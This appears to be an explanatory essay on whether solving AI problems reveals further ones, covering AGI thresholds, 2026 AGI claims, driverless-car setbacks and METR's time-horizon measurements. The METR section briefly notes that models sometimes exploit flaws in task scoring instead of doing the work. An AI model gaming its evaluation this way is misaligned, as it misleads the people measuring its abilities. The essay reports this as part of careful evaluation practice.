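# Open problems between current AI and human-level ability, and whether solving them reveals more

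## The image of further hills and the meaning of "human-level"

The hills argument is that each solved problem in artificial intelligence (AI) reveals more unsolved ones, so progress does not show how close machines are to human-level ability. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, expressed it as an image in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), futurist Martin Ford's book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, a computer adjusts a many-layered network of simple processing units until the network handles its training examples well.

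Ford had asked Bengio what still had to happen to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ford treats as another name for human-level AI. Bengio answered that researchers were climbing a hill, excited at how far they had come, and that as they neared the top they could see a series of other hills ahead. The first hill was discovering how to train deeper networks. At first, researchers did not notice the limits of their systems because they were still working out the first few steps. Researchers saw the limits once the networks performed well. Bengio thought, for instance, that the networks lacked a grasp of cause and effect, which people rely on in situations unlike any they have met. Someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and decide what to do. Networks in 2018 also learned mostly from answers people had supplied by hand, possibly hundreds of millions of them.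 Beyond these visible gaps, Bengio said, it was "impossible to tell how many more breakthroughs" human-level intelligence would take. When Ford pressed for a date, Bengio declined to give one, "because we have no clue", and said only that it would not come in the next few years.

Bengio credited the image to his friend Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, then at Facebook. Ford also interviewed LeCun, who thought the first mountain still lay ahead. Climbing it meant getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do in their first months. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the AI Podcast, he said he could see this mountain but did not know whether there were 50 more behind it. He also used the image to explain that earlier researchers had been too optimistic because they saw only the first peak. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, named an early program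 the General Problem Solver, but it proved useless in practice because the effort of solving the interesting problems grew exponentially.

Bengio and LeCun were counting different things. Bengio's first hill ends with networks that train well, which is roughly where LeCun's first mountain begins. Since hills don't all represent the same amount of difficulty, even a correct count of them would not measure how far current AI is from human-level ability.

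The image implies a minimum amount of remaining work, since researchers have to climb at least the hills they can see. This is how Bengio could rule out the next few years and still refuse to name a date. But the image sets no maximum, and taken alone it gives no reason to think human-level AI is remote. In June 2019, Bengio told Takahashi in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI* that the obstacles then in sight might be the last ones, or there might be ten more big challenges that nobody yet perceived. The dates Ford collected suggest that the visible hills did little to constrain forecasts. Asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of human-level AI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said about 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

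### Models, agents, benchmarks and human baselines

A model is a trained AI system. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a network's connections whenever the network makes mistakes, and users later run the network with the final strengths. Most models in the debate about human-level AI are large language models, which produce text, computer code or actions from input given by a person or program. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts guided, distinguishes a model from the product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

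An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a store of notes. The surrounding software can change the result a lot. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, got its most spectacular test result in a company-specific setup that saved and condensed a long interaction so that the model could keep track of where it was. Some critics count such help against the model. Bauschard replies that people use notebooks and calculators, and nobody takes those away before judging human intelligence.

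A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and with people. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, leading models scored over 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on another of graduate-level science questions. Judging whether these scores are human-level requires a human baseline, which is the score that a described group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. The group needs to be described because a score higher than first-year students' may be well below their professors'.

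AI ability can also be measured by how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people complete a large suite of tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long they took, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR can then report the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured in human working time.

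### Three thresholds

Ford asked about dates without specifying which people or tasks AI should be compared with, and the phrase "human-level" is still vague about both. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, who helped promote the term AGI before companies adopted it, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". That may be true of intelligence, but measuring how far AI has to go requires an endpoint, and at least three are in use.

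| Threshold | People in the comparison | Tasks | Verdict on diagnosing a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | A typical adult | Mental tasks | Reached |
| Expert | A trained specialist in each field | Mental tasks in that field | Reached for accuracy in some simulations; not for dependable use in clinics |
| All work | Whoever does the job now | Everything the job involves, physical work included | Not reached |

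The verdicts on diagnosis follow from evidence that Bengio and colleagues assembled in February 2026. AI systems can take a written case, or question a patient in conversation, and list possible illnesses. In specific simulated settings, they are more accurate than human physicians. A typical adult has no medical training, so a system that outperforms physicians on such cases easily meets the adult threshold.

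The expert threshold is harder to apply, because a physician's competence includes getting ordinary cases right consistently. Bengio and colleagues judge that the systems lack the reliability and consistency that real clinics require. Readers of the same studies can therefore conclude that AI has reached expert level if they take the term to mean accuracy on a set of cases, or that it has not if they take it to mean fitness to practise.

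Under the all-work threshold the answer is plainly no. A physician examining a sick child also has to press on the abdomen, look into the ears and take blood, and robots are not ready to do this. Bengio and colleagues found that robots could follow a simple spoken command, such as cleaning a kitchen, in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but still coped badly with odd-shaped objects and unexpected events.

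### Ability in December 2026

In the same survey Bengio and colleagues listed five kinds of task that, by the agreement of most experts, general-purpose AI could not do:

- carry out multi-day projects independently
- write text without false statements at very high reliability
- do useful physical work through robots, such as household chores
- solve mathematical and scientific problems that call for novel insight
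- perform as well in languages with little digital presence as in English

The item on mathematics lasted about nine months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and found all the steps valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same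 day as the Riemann proof.

The item on multi-day projects has also weakened. In the February survey, the most capable systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's updated measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because METR added much longer tasks to its suite in between, but they clearly show that systems can now complete longer tasks.

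AI systems also fail at tasks that look elementary. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. A pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a whole task. Irrelevant information in a mathematics problem could significantly lower a model's accuracy, and in one study models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, so some of these gaps may have narrowed or closed since then.

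AI ability is still uneven. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR published these findings on the day that Alpöge announced the Riemann proof.

Bengio and colleagues call such a profile jagged, meaning that a model far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Jaggedness changes how the three thresholds relate to one another. For people, the thresholds are more or less ordered by difficulty, with the typical adult lowest and the expert higher, since a professional mathematician can nearly always count the cups on a table. But a model can surpass the experts in one field and still miss the adult threshold on some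 everyday task, so meeting a threshold that looks harder does not guarantee meeting one that looks easier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, therefore asks for consistency as well as breadth. In Bauschard's summary, his definition of AGI excludes a system that is brilliant in one setting and strangely helpless in another.

Jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability across tasks, also complicates the image of further hills. The image places all researchers at the same height on one slope, looking out at the problems that remain. In 2026, those problems look very different to researchers in number theory than to those in robotics.

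### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model meets the definition. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

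Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, agreed that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collects several objections from others who did not. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, saw meaningful progress in the model but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the standard itself. OpenAI has at times defined AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, and she asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

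Much of this disagreement is about thresholds. Walsh applied the adult threshold and allowed no gaps. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is closer to the all-work threshold, since much paid work is physical. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares mainly about generality, and he told Musser that AGI arrived years ago, when models first mastered language. Walsh, OpenAI and Agüera y Arcas could all accept every measurement of Astra and still disagree with one another.

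Measurements do bear on the charter's definition, though, and Brockman's case for Astra rested largely on its skill at operating a computer. In November the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the later GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for an employee. One small research group is a very limited sample of the economy, but analysis and writing should suit these models far better than nursing or plumbing.

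## How solving one problem exposes the next

The hills argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers judge how much work remains by the problems they can see.
2. When they solve one of those problems, they usually find others that they had missed or badly underrated.
3. They cannot tell from what they see now how many such problems are left, or how hard those will be.
4. Progress on the visible problems therefore does not show how close AI is to human-level ability.

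The conclusion is about what people can know. It could hold whether human-level AI is two years away or a hundred.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which three processes could make true. The first is masking, in which researchers cannot encounter a difficulty until they have dealt with an earlier one. The second is proxy failure, in which a system passes a test of some broad ability without having the ability. The third is redefinition, in which people stop counting a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it. Masking and proxy failure reveal work that already needed doing, while redefinition only makes the remaining distance look longer.

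### Masking

In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman used driverless cars to explain masking. A car that cannot stay in its lane cannot go out on public roads, so its developers learn nothing about windblown trash. Until the car can cope with trash, it cannot cover enough miles to meet many emergency crews. Developers can't know what the next problems will be until they have dealt with the current ones.

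This order is hard to escape because rare situations take many miles to encounter. Suppose a situation comes up about once every million miles. A test fleet that has driven 10,000 miles has about a 1% chance of having encountered it, while a fleet that has driven 270 million miles has probably encountered it about 270 times. Developers can simulate rare situations, but only those they have thought of.

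In 2007, a promising contest for robot cars, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, set off heavy investment. Sixteen years later, cars from Cruise and from Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but Newman judged that they were still not ready for general use. People had discovered that they could confuse a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood, which nobody Newman knew of had anticipated. One Cruise car had driven into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

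He saw the same pattern in cancer research. Once researchers had drugs that attacked cancer cells, they found that a drug could work for one patient and fail for another, and they came to see cancer as many different diseases. Treatments are now far better than they were in the 1970s, but researchers also have a longer list of problems to solve.

Driverless taxis have improved a lot since Newman's essay. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so the record may not describe the cars now on the road.

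Waymo has done less well on freeways. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers. By June 2026 its cars had entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update, as Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and gradually resumed them from late July.

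On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into another freeway construction zone. The next day, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

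Driverless cars also still have trouble at emergency scenes, the last stage in Newman's sequence. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews, as DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*.

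These failures support a modest version of masking. Construction and emergency crews were both on Newman's list in 2023, so developers knew about these problems but underestimated how hard they were. That can throw off an estimate as badly as not knowing about a problem at all. Waymo changed its software after the construction zone incidents in the spring, but the cars did the same thing in the fall.

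Data from California's utilities regulator also suggest that the remaining difficulties differ from those already solved. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows that Waymo's reported collisions fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters of 2026, although its cars drove 18% more miles. Remote staff still had to help a stopped car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as before. We would expect this if the cars keep meeting situations they can't handle alone, but it could also mean that Waymo was moving into unfamiliar areas or that its cars request help as a precaution.

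### Proxies that come apart

Chess used to be a proxy, a task that people treat as a sign of some wider ability. In the early days of computing, Newman writes, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, since the only known chess players were human. Programmers then built good chess programs that searched through possible moves and countermoves, a method of little use for tasks without a short list of legal moves.

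School and professional exams followed the same pattern. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 did very well on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Newman thinks almost anyone would have said five years earlier that this required substantial reasoning. In his view, GPT-4 showed that shallow reasoning was enough if the model had an enormous store of knowledge. He puts the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, in the same group.

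These exams work reasonably well for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation, remember last week's meeting and notice that a client is upset, so examiners don't test those abilities. Because a machine may pass without them, the exam measures much less in a machine than its name suggests.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) found the same weakness in language benchmarks. The best systems had outscored the human baseline, usually set by paid online workers, on several benchmarks named for reading comprehension or general language understanding. But many of these benchmarks contained statistical patterns that let a system pick the right answers without the skill being tested. Mitchell argued that the benchmarks' names misled people, and headlines announced that computers were getting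 better than humans at reading.

Mitchell connects this to an older criticism, the "first-step fallacy", a term coined by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described it as the belief that all work on computer intelligence lies on one continuous path to AI, so even a trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Mitchell uses this criticism to challenge the habit of calling each new system a first step. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

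The first-step fallacy is a more serious charge than the hills argument. Under the hills argument, a researcher who solves one problem has made progress, even if nobody knows how much work remains. If Dreyfus was right, some celebrated advances bring human-level ability no closer, and researchers will have to start again with a different method, like the monkey that has to come down from the tree.

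Mitchell's examples have aged differently. Deep Blue's search through chess moves was of little use outside games like chess. GPT-3 was an early example of the large language models that now write software and prove theorems, so it was a first step towards those models, though possibly not towards human-level ability. In 2021 it was hard to tell from the results alone which kind of advance GPT-3 was. This supports the hills argument's conclusion that progress is a poor guide to the distance remaining. It also shows that a critic can't dismiss an advance merely because people called it a first step.

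### Redefinition and the AI effect

People also tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect, and its best-known summary is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Reading printed letters and transcribing speech were once central problems in AI, but people began to treat them as ordinary engineering when systems could do them reliably.

The AI effect is the tendency to redefine "intelligence" as whatever machines can't do yet. By that definition, there will be unsolved problems of intelligence until machines can do everything, so counting them doesn't show how far AI is from human-level ability.

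Newman defends at least some moving of the goalposts. "Only by reaching the goal can we understand that the goal was incomplete," he writes. Before chess programs existed, nobody could have been certain that chess was separable from the rest of thinking, so on this account, people who changed their minds about chess had learned something about it.

Discovery and redefinition can look the same from outside, because in both cases people say that the solved task didn't show intelligence after all. Researchers can tell them apart by testing the system on other tasks that need the ability the original task was supposed to show, and that people who can do the original task can nearly always do too. If the system fails, the original task was a bad proxy for the ability, and there is still work to do. If it succeeds and people still refuse to credit it with the ability, they have changed the definition.

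The tasks have to be chosen in advance because AI ability is so uneven that a critic who looks for a failure afterwards will always find one. Failing to count cups is also weak evidence about a system's skill in algebra.

By this test, the change of mind about chess was a discovery. People had taken chess as a sign of general planning and reasoning. A strong human player can also plan a holiday, but Deep Blue couldn't. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a different case. AI has also solved other famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, so it would be redefinition to keep denying that it can do original mathematics on the grounds that it is only computing. It is still reasonable to deny that the proof shows human-level ability across the board, since proving theorems was never a good proxy for everything else that people do.

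The complaint that an AI system is "only computing" is useful when it leads to a prediction about where the system will fail. How a system works can be evidence for such a prediction. For example, anyone who knew that chess programs searched through legal moves could have predicted that they would be no help in writing a novel.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the hills argument fits any outcome because it includes no estimate of how many hills there are or how big they are. If progress stalls, researchers have met another hill, and if it is fast, more hills still lie behind the ones they have just climbed.

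We can make the argument more precise by comparing the work researchers finish with the work they discover. If E is the estimated work remaining, solving a problem subtracts its difficulty, s, and the newly exposed problems add d. The new estimate is E − s + d.

Suppose researchers think that 100 units of work remain. They finish 20 and discover 15 that they hadn't counted, so the new estimate is 95. They have done 20 units of work, but their estimate has fallen by only 5. What happens next depends on the size of later discoveries:

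| Work discovered each time researchers finish 20 units | Total work |
|---|---|
| 15 at first, then half as much each time | About 130 units |
| 15 every time | 400 units |
| 15 at first, then 20 or more each time | No end |

The same first step could begin a job slightly bigger than planned, one four times as big as planned, or one that never ends. So people who use the hills argument to claim that human-level AI is far off need evidence that discoveries aren't shrinking. It isn't enough that there have always been more hills so far, because that is true in every row of the table.

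Newman draws the stronger conclusion that estimates extrapolated from current abilities are always likely to be optimistic, and in 2023 he expected human-level AI to take decades. Some past forecasts support him. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and a 2016 forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. But forecasters who know about this bias may overcorrect for it. Newman himself mentions many confident predictions that AI would take a long time to do some task, which it then did almost immediately.

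The unknown problems may also be few or easy, as Bengio acknowledged in 2019. Critics have also disagreed about whether a supposed obstacle was real. In 1968, the AI researcher Seymour Papert wrote *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which ridiculed Dreyfus for arguing that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who gave Ford the date 2200, argues in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that people can't estimate how hard something is to build until they know what technology it needs. He compares deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes changed the world and kept getting better, but no improvement would have taken one to the Moon. That took rockets, which work on different principles.

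No one 200 years ago could have shown whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough to put people in orbit. The answer depended on how much energy the fuel released and on the strength of Earth's gravity. If Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, gravity at the surface would be twice as strong, and today's rockets probably couldn't do it. At four times the width, chemical rockets might never be powerful enough. Brooks thinks researchers are equally ignorant about human-level intelligence, because they don't yet know what kind of machine would have it.

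This is a good reply to anyone who assumes the remaining problems are easy, but it applies equally to anyone who assumes they are hard. If nobody can estimate the difficulty, Brooks can't either, yet he concludes that human-level AI will be out of reach for "a long, long time". He admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. A reader commenting on his essay also pointed out that there is only empty space between Earth and the Moon, whereas the way to human-level AI should be full of useful partial results. The reader suggested comparing AI with the chemistry of living things. People once thought this chemistry needed a vital force, but chemists gradually learned to build it piece by piece.

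A third objection is that one method may solve several problems at once. Broadly the same kind of language model has handled essays, summaries and the bar exam, so developers didn't need a separate breakthrough for each. If the remaining problems are connected in this way, researchers could solve even a long list of them quickly.

Newman anticipated this point but drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence. He thought the tasks language models had mastered by 2023 were one achievement repeated. A new employee could do any of them in the first five minutes on the job, without background information, and none took more than a few minutes of work in a single pass. He compared this to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but leads nobody to expect that the same player will win the Tour de France.

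Newman was right that the tasks had much in common. He also had good reason to think the limit on task length would last, but language models can now finish some week-long software tasks, which usually need planning and revision. He had doubted only that making models bigger would be enough, and developers have also made other changes, such as adding software that keeps notes for the model.

Connections between problems can also slow progress. If several tasks depend on one missing ability, such as lasting memory, solving the easier parts of each task won't complete any of them. This is another reason not to measure the remaining work by counting problems.

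### Three predictions

The hills argument can be tested by predicting what should happen if hidden problems are common and large. One prediction is that models will at first score near zero on new tests. If models passed the old tests without the abilities those tests were meant to measure, even the best models should do badly on a test aimed at those abilities. High initial scores on new tests would count against the argument.

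People who design tests often throw out tasks that current models can already do, so these tests start near zero whether or not many hard problems remain. Low scores are better evidence of remaining problems when the designers took the tasks from ordinary work or life before trying any of them on a model. It also matters how long the low scores last. If models go from zero to the human baseline in a few months, the newly exposed problem was small.

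The second prediction is that practical use will lag behind test scores. Tests leave out much of what happens in real conditions, so a system with excellent results should still run into trouble when people start to rely on it. Waymo's cars fit this pattern because they had a very good overall crash record but were banned from California's freeways in the same year. Laws, costs and habits also delay technology that works perfectly, so a delay supports the hills argument only if the system keeps failing at the job. California's ban supports it because the cars drove into construction zones, but a wait for an airport permit would not.

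The third prediction is that estimates of the remaining distance to human-level AI will shrink more slowly than test scores rise. Suppose researchers expect human-level AI in 20 years, and scores then improve much faster than they had assumed. They should bring the date forward if their estimate already included all the remaining work. If they keep the same date, they have probably discovered new problems that cancel out the gains. Checking this requires asking similar groups of people the same question over several years, with a fixed definition of human-level AI, because changing the definition would distort the answers.

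According to Mitchell, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2018 gave median dates between 2040 and 2060 for an even chance of human-level AI. If researchers still gave those dates today, after scores had risen faster than they expected, that would support the hills argument. Much earlier dates would suggest that they had found fewer new problems than the argument predicts, or easier ones.

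## How researchers measure the distance to human level

To check whether new problems keep pace with progress, researchers have to measure how far AI is from human level. They have scored models against a list of human abilities, timed people on the tasks that models can finish (time horizons), combined many benchmarks into one number (composite indices), and asked experts for their judgement. The results differ partly because the methods have different end points, and time horizons and composite indices have no built-in end point.

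### Ability profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a slightly stricter version of the adult threshold. The paper also lists abilities that machines still lack. Bengio, who once said nobody could count the remaining problems, is a co-author.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored models out of 100 across ten areas of ability, each worth 10 points. They adapted the areas from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind many modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people large numbers of tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues divided each area into narrower abilities, tested models on those, and added up the points.

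| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that pace, models would reach 100 in early 2029. But GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 in three of the ten areas: storing memories, retrieving them and working quickly. If those three never improved and the other seven reached full marks, the total would stop at 77.

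The total can also hide a complete failure. A model with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth scores 90, and so does a model with 9 points in every area. If the zero is for storing long-term memories, the first model forgets everything it learns on the job, a condition that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. A geometric mean would expose this failure because it multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero by that measure, which hides all the progress between them.

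Which average is better depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that it can't. The paper lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and holds that progress on one is not progress on the others. That would be a reason to watch a model's lowest score instead of its total. But Bakshi started with 30 candidates, merged some of them, and calls the list provisional. Two people who agree about everything a model can do will get different percentages if one divides the same abilities into 23 parts and the other into ten.

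Another difficulty is that a model with full marks in a subject cannot score any higher in it. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later could not have raised the score. This limit makes sense if the aim is to find out what a model lacks compared with an educated adult, but it also means that a model can transform a field of research without getting any closer to 100.

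### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) uses ranks instead of a percentage and rates systems separately for performance and generality. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

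In 2023, Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. They placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level of general AI. Bakshi notes that no deployed system had reached the Competent level of general AI at the time.

To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues did not fix the list of tasks or say how many count as "most", and a jagged model's rating can depend heavily on both. Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and does worse than an unskilled person on the other 40. The model is a Virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but does not even qualify as Emerging if it means at least 80%.

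### Time horizons

METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which avoids the need for a list of human abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method as it was before the November 2026 update.

METR uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete them as fast as possible. For most tasks, METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow workers less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

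Next, METR runs each model six times on every task. Staff check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR (2026) gives the formula for any other success rate p:

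horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the expression in brackets is 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 4 hours if β is 1, but only 1 hour if β is 0.5. METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) acknowledges that if a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower its estimated 80% horizon even though the model hasn't got worse at anything.

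People often misread these figures. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. METR means something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

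METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The table combines its estimates with one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
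| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. This problem is called saturation, when models score too near the top of a benchmark for the scores to distinguish them. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

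The estimate of about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, came from the suite that METR extended in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of the update.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold each year. METR's original estimate, covering 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. With the January suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Some of the difference between suites came from the choice of tasks. The January changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and more than halved that of one version of GPT-4, so progress between them looked faster although neither model had changed.

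### How far to trust the horizons

The human times are a weak point, because METR's calculation treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

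The doubling time holds up better because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, so the rate of growth stays the same. The rate would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

When growth is this fast, even a large error in the horizon corresponds to a fairly short time. When the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is a bigger problem because its upper end is more than 12 times its lower end, a difference of about 13 months at the same rate.

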